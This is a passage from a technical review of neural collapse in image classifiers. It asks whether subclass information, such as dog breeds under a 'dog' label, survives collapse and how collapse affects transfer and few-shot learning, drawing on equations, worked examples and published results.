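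The two CIFAR datasets are fairly comparable in one respect, since both average five subclasses per coarse class and so have the same ceiling. MNIST has two coarse classes but a gap of only three points, which understates the difference because its scores are close to 100 per cent. The SupCon probe misclassified 4.6 per cent of digits, nearly three times the InfoNCE probe's 1.6 per cent. SupCon made about twice as many errors as InfoNCE on CIFAR-10, about a tenth more on CIFAR-100, and hardly more on TinyImageNet. The relative increase in errors was therefore largest on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two datasets with two coarse classes.

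However, these four datasets cannot establish the cause because they differ in many other ways. For example, CIFAR-10's coarse classes are unequal, with six animal subclasses and four vehicle subclasses, and SupCon is known to have difficulty with two unequal classes. A stronger test would divide the same images into 2, 5, 10 and 20 coarse classes and keep everything else fixed.

Later evidence from more classes gives the view weaker support. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with different mixtures of SupCon and a self-supervised loss. They measured within-class variance on a scale where total variance cannot exceed 1. With SupCon alone, within-class variance was 0.014, so collapse was nearly complete. Linear probes on 11 other datasets still averaged 68.0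 per cent, about one point below the best mixture's 69.1. The self-supervised loss alone left a within-class variance of 0.83 but averaged 63.1.

On dog breeds, the difference was even larger. SupCon alone reached 62.0 per cent and the self-supervised loss 46.2, the reverse of the order in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The 2025 test is not strictly coarse-to-fine, because the new categories need not lie inside the 100 training classes. In the same work, a network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes did transfer worst to CIFAR-100 when its within-class variance was zero, as Chen and colleagues would expect. But Lee and colleagues measured the variance at the output of the projection head and removed the head before fitting their probes, so the features the probes used may have varied much more than the measured outputs.

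## The case that subclass structure survives collapse

Features can have low within-class variance and still distinguish the subclasses. If beagles lie slightly to one side of the "dog" mean and whippets slightly to the other, a classifier can separate them as long as the scatter within each breed is smaller than the gap between the breeds. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) argue in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that trained networks are often in this state. Their networks collapse by coarse class in the way Papyan and colleagues described, but the small variation that remains follows the subclasses.

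Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, had already found separate subclasses in the features of networks trained on coarse labels. They were looking for groups on which a classifier's poor performance goes unnoticed because no label marks them. In a collection of skin photographs labelled "benign" or "malignant", about half the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. Sohoni and colleagues trained a network on the two labels and then clustered the features of the benign images. In the clusters made up mainly of patch-free images, more than 99 per cent of the images had no patch, and together these clusters held more than 97 per cent of the patch-free images. The result was weaker for photographs of faces. In a network trained to recognise blond hair, one cluster contained about 88 per cent of the blond men, but only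 about 14 per cent of the images in that cluster showed blond men.

Sohoni and colleagues explain the separation by differences in accuracy between subclasses. A classifier's answer depends only on the features, so if two subclasses had the same distribution of features, it would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that their feature distributions differ. Yang and colleagues found separate subclasses even where there was no such gap, and in networks that had already collapsed.

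### Small variance and lost information

A small example shows why variance is a poor guide to information. Give each photograph two features. The first, the class axis, is $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats. The second, the subclass axis, is $+a$ for beagles and $-a$ for whippets, and it separates two equally common breeds of cat in the same way. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the second feature. A linear probe can then tell the breeds apart by the sign of that feature, and its accuracy is

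$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than $t$ standard deviations above its mean. The variance within "dog" along the subclass axis is $a^2+\sigma^2$.

| Offset $a$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Variance within "dog" | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 84% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000101 | almost 100% |
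| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50% |

With an offset of 0.1 and noise of 0.01, each breed's mean lies ten standard deviations from the boundary, so the probe makes practically no errors. Raising the noise to 0.1 reduces that distance to one standard deviation and the accuracy to 84 per cent, even though the variance rises. Shrinking offset and noise together by a factor of 100 cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000 but does not change the accuracy. The first and last rows have almost the same variance, but a probe identifies the breed perfectly in one and does no better than chance in the other. Accuracy depends on the size of the offset relative to the noise. The ceiling under complete collapse applies only when the offset is exactly zero.

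The usual NC1 ratio doesn't register the subclass axis in this example. Dogs average $(1, 0)$ and cats $(-1, 0)$. If the class axis has noise of variance $s^2$, then

$$\Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}s^2&0\\0&a^2+\sigma^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)=\frac{s^2}{2}.$$

The result does not depend on $a$ or $\sigma$. With $s = 0.01$, NC1 is 0.00005 whether the breeds are 0.002 apart or 2,000 apart. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is zero on every direction orthogonal to the centred class means.

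In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu (2023) showed that real training can produce such a mismatch. They proved that, when features outnumber classes and the loss has no direct penalty on features, within-class variance can be arbitrarily large without changing the loss or $\Sigma_B$. They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ordinary weight decay and split the within-class variance into two parts. The part along the directions of the class means fell steadily, while the part at right angles to them kept growing. That growth could be noise rather than useful differences. Xu and Liu's replacement for NC1, computed from coarse labels, can't show whether subclass differences survive either. In the example above, it stays near zero, its value for complete collapse, whether or not the breeds differ.

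Later work on much larger data suggests that at least some of this variation is meaningful. *BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 214 million images of organisms to tell species apart. Differences within a species, such as between males and females or young and adult animals, lay in directions nearly at right angles to differences between species, and they became easier to separate as the training data grew. The training matched images with text giving each organism's full taxonomic classification, so this does not directly test plain class labels. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) likewise argues, from measurements on 14 language models, that leftover within-class variation carries information and is not just unfinished collapse.

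### Ten classes under five labels

To test whether subclass differences survive in a collapsed network, Yang and colleagues combined the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five coarse classes with known subclasses. They numbered the original classes from 0 to 9 and merged those with the same remainder after division by 5, which paired aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with lorries. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five coarse labels for 350 epochs, trying three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. In the run they describe in most detail, NC1 and NC2 for the coarse classes behaved as in earlier studies of neural collapse.

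They then measured the average squared distance between the features of every two original classes $i$ and $j$:

$$D_{i,j}=\operatorname{Ave}_{u,v}\,\|h_{u,i}-h_{v,j}\|^2 ,$$

where $h_{u,i}$ is the feature vector of the $u$-th image of class $i$, and the average runs over all pairs with one image from each class. If the coarse labels alone determined the features, an aeroplane would be as close to a dog as to another aeroplane. On a ten-by-ten map of the distances, where darker cells mean smaller values, this would produce three equally dark lines: the main diagonal, for each class with itself, and two parallel lines, for each class with its partner. If the images alone determined the features, only the diagonal would be dark.

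The trained network fell between these two cases. At epoch 20 the diagonal was already emerging, and the lines for partner classes appeared later. By epoch 350 all three lines were dark, but the diagonal was clearly the darkest. An aeroplane was therefore much closer to a dog than to a ship, and closer still to other aeroplanes. Because $D$ counts distance in every direction, including those NC1 leaves out, differences within coarse classes had in fact become small compared with differences between them. When Yang and colleagues extended the training to 1,000 epochs, the two original classes were still visible as separate groups. The structure therefore outlasts an ordinary training run, though this result doesn't establish what would happen in the limit of endless training.

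The images also influenced the features when the labels were too fine. Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, so the network had to memorise an arbitrary distinction. Early in training, the features formed 10 groups instead of 20. At the end, the two random halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, whereas a perfect simplex would place all 20 labels equally far apart.

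### Recovering the original classes

Yang and colleagues measured how many individual images a classifier could sort correctly, which a distance map does not show. Their test uses no original labels for training.

They start with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. It measures closeness relative to the spacing around each point, so shrinking all the features of a coarse class by the same factor would leave the drawing essentially unchanged. It can therefore reveal differences that are tiny next to the gaps between coarse classes. They then apply k-means within each coarse class, which divides the points into a chosen number of groups, here two, so that points lie as close as possible to the mean of their group. The five coarse classes yield ten groups, which serve as reconstructed labels. They train a linear probe to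 predict these labels from the network's original features and run it on CIFAR-10's test images.

K-means groups the images without identifying which original class each group matches, so Yang and colleagues try every assignment of groups to classes and report the best score. This leaves little room for luck, because with 2,000 test images in each coarse class, a random split would score only slightly above 50 per cent even under the best assignment. The ceiling under complete collapse is also 50 per cent.

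The probe scored above 93 per cent, about the same as a probe trained on the true labels and a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes from the start. The result also holds for images outside the training set, which matters because a network could keep subclass structure only for images it had memorised.

However, the way the classes were merged made the task easier than the kennel club's. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and the five coarse labels separate 40 of them, including cats and dogs, cars and lorries, and deer and horses. The network therefore had to learn the hardest distinctions in CIFAR-10 during training, and only five pairs, such as aeroplanes and dogs, shared a label. Chen and colleagues' "animal" and "vehicle" labels leave 21 pairs unseparated, including cats and dogs, and their probe reached 71.1 per cent on a network trained with cross-entropy alone. The two teams used different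 architectures, so the merging may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the 93 per cent should not be read as what a network would score on breeds after training on "dog".

### Similar subclasses stay entangled

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official coarse classes of CIFAR-100, which group related things, and plotted the features of each coarse class with t-SNE. Among the vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stood apart from them. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters were mixed, and the other three subclasses were more distinct. When they instead assigned the 100 classes to 20 coarse classes at random, the subclasses separated much better. Collapse by coarse class therefore mixes subclasses that look alike more than others, and these are usually the ones a fine-grained task requires telling apart.

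They reproduced the pattern with artificial data, where they could control similarity directly. They drew points from eight clusters, merged the clusters in pairs, and trained a small network on the merged labels. They measured subclass structure by dividing the average squared distance between subclasses of one coarse class by the average squared distance within a subclass. A ratio of 1 means no visible subclass structure. The ratio rose with the distance between paired clusters, the number of input dimensions, and the number of hidden units. Weight decay made no difference in this setting.

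In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) found the same contrast with larger images and networks. They trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on groups of ImageNet classes that share visual features, including a set of 13 coarse classes with four subclasses each. They then clustered the features of held-out images within each coarse class and compared the clusters with the true subclasses, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. With these visually similar groups, the score was low but above zero in every layer. It was substantially higher when the same subclasses were assigned to coarse classes at random.

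Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that a network can recognise a natural class by features its members share, such as a dog's muzzle and fur, without learning anything about breeds. A class made of aeroplanes and dogs has no such shared features, so the simplest solution may be to learn to recognise each and give both the same label. On this account, the features of the merged CIFAR-10 classes contain the subclasses because the network had to learn them for the coarse task.

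Clustering can also miss subclass information. An algorithm without breed labels may divide dogs by background or pose if these vary more than breed does, and Nguyen and Kornblith found that the layers with the best clusters were not always those with the best linear probes. Their low clustering scores on natural classes therefore don't prove that the subclasses were gone. But linear probes have shown heavier losses in other experiments. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* reports a subclass accuracy of only 26 per cent after SupCon training on CIFAR-100's 20 official superclasses.

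### Networks that do not show the effect

The result also depends on the architecture. A DenseNet-121 trained on the merged CIFAR-10 classes behaved like the ResNet-18, but a VGG-18 did not. In the VGG-18's distance maps, all three dark lines appeared almost at once and remained about equally dark, so even early in training, aeroplane images were roughly as close to dog images as to other aeroplane images. Yang and colleagues call VGG a counterexample to some extent and do not identify the cause. They also found that some learning rates and weight decay strengths produced clearer subclass structure than others.

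Equal average distances do not quite prove that the VGG features had lost the subclasses. Suppose beagles and whippets lie 0.03 on either side of their shared mean along one of 502 features, and every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average squared distance is then 0.1004 between two beagles and 0.1040 between a beagle and a whippet. That difference of less than 4 per cent would be hard to see on a distance map, yet a linear probe that used the right axis would be 99.9 per cent accurate. A probe on the VGG features would therefore be a better test than the distance maps.

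Nguyen and Kornblith's results also cast doubt on the idea that VGG networks fail in general, since the subclasses in their VGG-16 became much easier to recover when they shuffled the coarse classes. They found weaker subclass clusters in vision transformers than in ResNets of similar accuracy. Chen and colleagues used a small vision transformer, which may partly explain why their results differ from those of Yang's team.

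### A theorem for four clusters

Yang and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce separate features for subclasses with the same label. The data consist of four equally large clusters in $d$ dimensions. An example from cluster $p$ is

$$x=\mu^{(p)}+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\kappa^2 I),$$

so it is the cluster's mean plus random noise of equal strength in every direction. The four means have the same length $\tau$ and are at right angles to one another. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label $+1$, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label $-1$. We can think of the first two as beagles and whippets.

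The network has one layer of $m$ hidden units. Unit $r$ computes $g(w_r\cdot x)$, where $g(z)=z^3/3$ for $z$ between $-1$ and $1$ and continues as a straight line outside that range. The output is the sum of all the units, and the list of their values is the feature vector $h(x)$. Training starts from small random weights $w_r$ and lowers the loss $-y f(x)/2$, where $y$ is the label and $f(x)$ the output. Under the theorem's conditions, after a suitable number of steps and with high probability,

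$$\|h(x_{i_1})-h(x_{i_2})\|\;\ll\;\|h(x_{i_1})-h(x_{i_3})\|$$

for any two examples $i_1, i_2$ from cluster 1 and any example $i_3$ from cluster 2. Two beagles have much more similar features than a beagle and a whippet, although no label distinguishes the breeds.

The proof follows each unit's response to the cluster means. Because $g$ is cubic, a unit's response to the mean beagle grows at a rate proportional to its square. A positive response grows faster and faster, while a negative one moves slowly towards zero. By chance, about a quarter of the units start with a positive response to beagles and a negative one to whippets, and they keep this difference for all the steps the theorem covers. The response to the noise in any single photograph stays much smaller, because a quarter of all examples share each mean but each noise vector appears in only one example. The features thus depend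 more on the breed than on the individual photograph.

The theorem covers a much narrower situation than the experiments. It requires $d^{1/3}$ to be much larger than the number of training examples, so 100 examples would need far more than a million input dimensions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each. The analysis also stops while the units' responses are still small, and the loss has no minimum that could pull the two breeds together. The theorem therefore explains how separate subclass features can arise early in training, but the evidence that they survive the terminal phase is still only experimental.

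The assumption that subclass means are at right angles matters most for coarse-to-fine transfer. Under this assumption, beagles and whippets share no feature that could identify both as dogs. Suppose instead that their means were $u+v_1$ and $u+v_2$, where $u$ is a shared "dog" part and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are at right angles to $u$ and to each other. Their inner product would then be $\|u\|^2$ instead of zero, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore fits the merged aeroplanes and dogs better than it fits breeds. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses data with such shared features and reaches the opposite conclusion, that a network trained on coarse labels can hardly detect the subclass features.

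### When small differences are usable

Suppose the breeds remain separate, but the difference between them is tiny. Whether the kennel club can use that difference depends on the classifier and the number of labelled photographs. For an ideal linear probe with no penalty on its weights, the size of the difference doesn't matter. If collapse has shrunk the subclass axis by a factor of 100, the probe can multiply the corresponding weight by 100 and produce the same scores. Xu and Liu point out that the same holds for any invertible linear transformation of the features.

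A penalty on large weights changes this. In the example, a weight of 50 turns an offset of 0.1 into a score of 5, but an offset of 0.001 needs a weight of 5,000 to reach the same score. The penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, which rises from 2,500 to 25 million. A strongly regularised probe will therefore rely on larger differences between the photographs, even if these have little to do with breed. Limiting the number of training steps has a similar effect. At the same learning rate, the smaller offset produces a gradient 100 times weaker and needs a weight 100 times larger, so learning it takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps.

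Nearest-neighbour classifiers depend directly on distance, because they give each photograph the label of the closest labelled photograph. If a third feature describes the background and has a standard deviation of 0.5 among dogs, differences in background add 0.5 on average to the squared distance between two dogs, whereas a difference in breed adds only 0.04, even with the larger offset of 0.1. The nearest neighbour of a beagle on a lawn will often be a whippet on a similar lawn. A linear probe can avoid this mistake by giving the background a weight of zero, but it needs enough labelled photographs to learn that weight.

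With five photographs of each breed, the average backgrounds of the two breeds typically differ by about 0.32 by chance, which is more than the true distance of 0.2 between the breeds. A classifier that compares new photographs with the two averages would mostly be comparing backgrounds. With 5,000 photographs of each breed, the chance difference falls to about 0.01 and the classifier works well. But if collapse has reduced the distance between breeds to 0.002, even 5,000 photographs of each are too few for this method.

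Rescaling the features can help. If the club divides each feature by its standard deviation among dogs, the beagles and whippets in the low-noise example move to about $+1$ and $-1$, and the background no longer dominates. Rescaling magnifies noise along with the offset, so it can't raise the 84 per cent in the noisier case. It also helps less when hundreds of other features contain only noise, because it makes them as large as the feature that separates the breeds.

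Rounding can make the loss permanent. Engineers often store features as 16-bit numbers, which are spaced about 0.001 apart near 1. If a feature is close to 1 for every dog and the breeds differ by 0.0001, most beagles and whippets will be stored as the same value, and no later rescaling can separate them.

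## The case that collapse helps transfer to new classes

Collapse also shrinks the chance differences in background and pose that mislead a classifier trained on few labelled photographs, so it might help a network learn new classes. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argue in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that it does, provided the network has trained on enough classes.

In few-shot learning, a classifier must learn new classes from a handful of labelled examples. Researchers had developed special algorithms for this problem, but two teams reported in 2020 that a simpler method could compete with them: train an ordinary network on many classes, freeze it, and fit a new classifier to its features. Galanti and colleagues argue that the simpler method works because collapse extends from the training images to new images of the same classes, and then to classes the network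 has never seen.

### How small variance limits errors

Their argument rests on a measure called class-distance normalised variance. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean features of class $i$ over all its possible images, and let $v_i$ be the average squared distance of those images from the mean. For two classes,

$$V_{ij}=\frac{v_i+v_j}{2\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}.$$

Unlike NC1, this ratio counts scatter in every direction and applies to one pair of classes at a time.

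A small $V_{ij}$ guarantees that a very simple classifier works. A nearest-mean classifier assigns each image to the class whose mean is closest. If $d$ is the distance between the two means, an image of class $i$ can end up in the wrong class only if its features lie at least $d/2$ from $\mu_i$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction $v_i/(d/2)^2 = 4v_i/d^2$ of the class lies that far out. Averaging over two equally common classes gives

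$$\text{error}\;\le\;4V_{ij}.$$

If each class has a variance of 0.04 and their means are 2 apart, $V_{ij}$ is 0.01 and the classifier misclassifies at most 4 per cent of images.

In practice the means are unknown, and there may be more than two classes. For $k$ classes, with each mean estimated from $n$ labelled examples, Galanti and colleagues prove a bound of $16(k-1)V(1+1/n)$ on the error. Going from one example per class to five lowers the last factor only from 2 to 1.2, so the bound depends little on $n$, which fits the observation that a handful of examples can be enough. The bound is loose, though. With five classes and five examples per class it equals $76.8V$, and since random guessing is wrong 80 per cent of the time, it is informative only when $V$ is below about 0.01.

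### From pretraining classes to new ones

The bound is useful for transfer only if $V$ is small for classes outside the training set. Galanti and colleagues first show that if $V$ is small on the training images of two classes, it should also be small on new images of those classes. The gap between $V$ on training images and $V$ on new images typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training images per class, as long as the class means stay well apart.

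For new classes, they treat a class the way statisticians usually treat an example. They assume that the pretraining classes and the later ones are all drawn at random from a large pool of possible classes. A network that separates a large random sample of the pool should then also separate most of the rest. In their second bound, the excess of $V$ on new classes falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of pretraining classes, so going from 5 classes to 60 would cut it by a factor of about 3.5. Kothapalli points out that the result needs both many classes and many examples of each.

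Galanti and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, including wide ResNets, on Mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS, FC-100 and the handwritten characters of EMNIST. They pretrained each network on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes, froze it, and fitted a regularised linear classifier to five new classes at a time. With five labelled images per class, their best variant reached 74.7 per cent accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, 82.9 on CIFAR-FS and 56.9 on FC-100, where guessing would give 20. With one image per class, it reached 61.3, 72.4 and 45.8. Other methods in their 2021 comparison did better with five images, reaching up to 82.1, 86.9 and 60.9, but their one-image result on FC-100 was the best reported.

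Adding pretraining classes weakened collapse on the pretraining data, strengthened it on new classes, and steadily raised few-shot accuracy. Networks trained on few classes had the smallest $V$ on those classes, because the task was easy, so the networks most collapsed on their pretraining data did not transfer best. Collapse carried over better when the network had learned more distinctions, although the extra classes presumably brought extra images as well. Except on EMNIST, $V$ remained much larger on new classes than on the pretraining classes.

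### Why the theorem does not reach subclasses

Suppose the company had trained its network on sixty kinds of animal, and a wildlife trust wanted to use it to tell otters from badgers. The theorem would apply if the sixty kinds were a fair sample of animals. It doesn't apply to the kennel club, because beagles and whippets are not new classes drawn from the same pool as "dog", "cat" and "horse". The network was trained on both breeds and rewarded for treating them alike.

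The effect on $V$ follows from splitting up the variance of "dog". If the two breeds are equally common and their means are a distance $d$ apart, then

$$v_{\text{dog}}=\frac{v_{\text{beagle}}+v_{\text{whippet}}}{2}+\frac{d^2}{4},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
V_{\text{beagle, whippet}}=\frac{v_{\text{dog}}}{d^2}-\frac14 .$$

Collapse drives $v_{\text{dog}}$ towards zero. Since $d^2$ cannot exceed $4v_{\text{dog}}$, the distance between the breeds also goes to zero, and the ratio $V$ could approach any non-negative value. With $v_{\text{dog}}=0.01$, breeds 0.2 apart give $V=0$, because breed then accounts for all the variation among dogs. Breeds 0.1 apart give 0.75, and breeds 0.02 apart give 24.75. Collapse of the coarse class is therefore compatible with perfect breed recognition and with none.

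The theorem's bound also fails in this case. It divides by the square of the smallest distance between any two class means in the pool, across all the networks that training might select. If the pool contains both breeds and one of those networks gives them the same mean, that distance is zero and the bound is infinite. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a minimum distance, and argue that a properly trained network will usually keep classes apart. That is plausible for otters and badgers, but coarse labels don't train a network to keep breeds apart.

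### The objection that collapse is a training-set effect

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran dispute the earlier step in the argument, that collapse on training images carries over to new images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, they use "collapse" only when variation vanishes as training continues, whatever the size of the training set. By this definition, collapse on new images would require even a network trained on ten images to send every new image to one of a few points. Galanti and colleagues show the weaker result that variation on new images becomes small when there are enough training images.

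Hui and colleagues showed that collapse on training images and collapse on test images can move in opposite directions. They trained a ResNet18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, stopping each run at the same very low training loss. Training on more images led to less variation on test images but more on training images. They caution that with unlimited training, variation on training images should vanish at every dataset size.

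Hui and colleagues also tested transfer from two coarse classes. They trained one network to separate odd from even digits using 1,000 MNIST images, and another, a ResNet18, to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal using 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They saved copies of each network at different points in pretraining, then fine-tuned every copy on the original classes, using 500 new MNIST images or 10,000 new CIFAR-10 images. On both datasets, the copies with more collapse on the training data were less accurate after fine-tuning.

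This is a true coarse-to-fine test, and strikingly, the damage persisted even though fine-tuning could change the whole backbone. But the more collapsed copies had also trained longer on the coarse task. Collapse may have caused the drop, or prolonged training may have caused both the collapse and the drop, for example by making the weights harder to change. The digit results are also imprecise because the test set had only 100 images, so each mistake lowered accuracy by a full percentage point. Hui and colleagues left out linear probes because they performed much worse than fine-tuning, so the experiment does not measure how well a classifier could perform on the frozen features.

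One answer to the objection is that few-shot learning does not need collapse in their strict sense. The nearest-mean bound requires $V$ to be small on new images, not zero, and both teams found that more training data reduces variation on new images. But this answer works only for classes that stay apart, so it does not address the coarse-to-fine result.

### Collapse on which data?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, answer the objection by distinguishing collapse on the pretraining data, where all dogs have similar features, from collapse on the downstream data, where the features of beagles are close together relative to their distance from those of whippets. They computed the same NC1 ratio for both, using the pretraining labels for the first and the downstream labels for the second, and found that the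 two relate differently to transfer.

On pretraining data, less collapse generally went with better transfer. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with different losses, then fitted a linear probe to the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

| Pretraining loss | NC1 on CIFAR-100 | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.001 | 54.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.771 | 71.2 |
| SupCon, linear projection head | 0.792 | 69.9 |
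| SupCon, two-layer projection head | 2.991 | 79.5 |

The most collapsed network trails the least collapsed by 25.6 points. But the four networks also differ in their losses and heads, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of collapse, and the two in the middle are in the wrong order. Accuracy also rises with less collapse only up to a point. When Li and colleagues varied data augmentation and adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), accuracy stopped improving once NC1 on the pretraining data passed about 1. In another experiment, accuracy was still improving at NC1 values above 2. There must be a limit somewhere, because an untrained network's features vary a great deal within each class but don't separate the classes.

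On downstream data the relationship was reversed, and more collapse went with higher accuracy. Li and colleagues found this in ResNet50s pretrained on CIFAR-100, in public ImageNet models, and across the layers of a single network. It also held for CLIP's image encoder, which was trained on images paired with captions. For CLIP, NC1 on the downstream training images predicted test accuracy better than training accuracy did, so it measured more than how well the probe fitted its training data.

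This result is less surprising than the first, since NC1 on the downstream labels largely measures how separable the new classes are. Downstream NC1 is also a less reliable guide to accuracy than the general pattern suggests. For the CIFAR-100 networks, NC1 on CIFAR-10 predicted accuracy on aircraft, textures and pets, but the correlation weakened when Li and colleagues measured NC1 on each of those datasets instead.

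Fine-tuning gives a clearer exception. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, a linear probe on a ResNet50 scored 90.9 per cent, with an NC1 of 1.49. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced NC1 to 0.12, but accuracy fell to 86.3 per cent. Fine-tuning had collapsed the features of the downstream training photographs without making the network better at recognising new ones, much as Hui and colleagues would expect.

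Lafrance (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, also stops short of full collapse on downstream labels. The method trains a small network to move frozen features towards a simplex for the new classes, then passes the result to a separate classifier. Training stops while some within-class variation remains, because the classifier can still use it. Among eight datasets with full-length control runs, stopping early gained about 0.4 percentage points where the stopping rule took effect before the time limit. The effect is small, but it suggests that complete collapse is not ideal even when the labels are exactly the ones a user wants.

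Collapse by breed is therefore useful to the kennel club, but pretraining on the label "dog" encourages collapse by species. Measuring how much collapse by breed remains after pretraining requires breed labels.

### Variation along one direction

Networks trained without labels often produce features that vary widely within a class, but few-shot classifiers built on these features work well. This is a problem for any account based on total variance, and two papers from Galanti's group address it.

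Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare two losses that both pull together altered copies of the same image. The self-supervised loss, a close relative of InfoNCE, pushes each image away from all other images. The supervised one pushes it away only from images of other classes, and its best solution is a fully collapsed simplex. The losses therefore differ only in the terms for other images of the same class. With $C$ balanced classes, those terms make up about $1/C$ of the total, and because cosines lie between $-1$ and $1$, no term can outweigh another by more than a factor of $e^2$. It follows that

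$$0\;\le\;\mathcal L_{\text{self}}-\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}\;\le\;\log\!\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big).$$

The upper limit is 0.007 for 1,000 classes, 0.33 for 20 and 2.13 for two, so self-supervised training resembles supervised training on fine labels much more closely than on coarse ones. The inequality holds for any division of the images into equal-sized classes, even a random one, so it does not explain why the features of beagles gather together. That grouping must come from the network, the images and the training. The inequality also assumes a temperature of 1. At the common value of 0.1, $e^2$ becomes $e^{20}$, and the limit for 1,000 classes rises to about 13.

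The same paper introduces a narrower measure of variance, which Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, develop further. Draw a line through the means of two classes. A nearest-mean classifier that knows both means checks only on which side of the midpoint an image falls along this line, so scatter at right angles to the line cannot cause a mistake. If $u_{ij}$ is the unit vector along the line and $\Sigma_i$ the covariance of class $i$, the directional variance is

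$$\tilde V_{ij}=\frac{u_{ij}^{\top}\Sigma_i\,u_{ij}}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}.$$

A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality then limits the share of class $i$ that the classifier mistakes for class $j$ to $4\tilde V_{ij}/(1+4\tilde V_{ij})$, which is less than $4\tilde V_{ij}$. The 2025 paper had a factor of 14 instead of 4. The 2026 paper proves that 4 is the smallest possible factor for a bound that uses only the variance.

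The difference can be large. In the earlier example with a background feature, the breeds are 0.2 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.01 along the line between them and 0.5 along the background. The total-variance measure $V$ is about 6.25, so the original bound allows any error rate. The directional variance is 0.0025, which limits the error to 1 per cent.

That figure assumes the club knows the two breed means exactly. When it has to estimate them from $m$ photographs of each breed, the 2026 theorem adds correction terms that shrink as $m$ grows. These terms depend on total variance, so collapse in the irrelevant directions still helps when labels are scarce. In this example, the full bound drops below 50 per cent only once the club has roughly 1,750 photographs of each breed.

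Luthra and colleagues pretrained four kinds of self-supervised model on Mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs. Directional variance fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125, while total variance fell only modestly and in some cases rose for a time. They then used publicly available encoders to test nearest-mean classifiers on randomly chosen pairs of classes. With moderate numbers of labelled images, the new bound followed the observed error fairly closely and fell below the 50 per cent error rate of random guessing, while the 2025 bound stayed above 50 per cent.

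This evidence supports the directional account for ordinary classes, but random pairs of Mini-ImageNet classes will rarely be as similar as two dog breeds, and none of the networks had been trained on coarse labels. Under coarse labels, collapse shrinks both the variation along the beagle–whippet line and the distance between the breeds, so we can't tell from collapse alone whether the directional ratio falls, and the same is true of the original ratio.

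The 2026 paper also proves that when one set of features serves two independent labellings well, such as colour and shape, the lines that separate the classes of one must be nearly at right angles to the lines that separate the classes of the other. The result also held in experiments on artificial images. But the proof does not extend to species and breed, which are not independent because an animal's breed determines its species.

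### Training networks to collapse

If collapse helps transfer, forcing a network to collapse further should help more. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Neural Collapse by Design*. They rescale all features and class weight vectors to length 1, so a network cannot lower its loss just by making them longer. Their most successful loss, NONL, then pulls each image towards the weight vector of its class and pushes that vector away from images of other classes.

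They froze the pretrained networks and trained new classifiers on eight datasets. NONL averaged 70.7 and cross-entropy 67.0, and NONL scored higher than cross-entropy on all but one dataset. A second new loss, NTCE, averaged 68.3. However, an older method that fixes the class weight vectors as a simplex before training averaged only 54.6.

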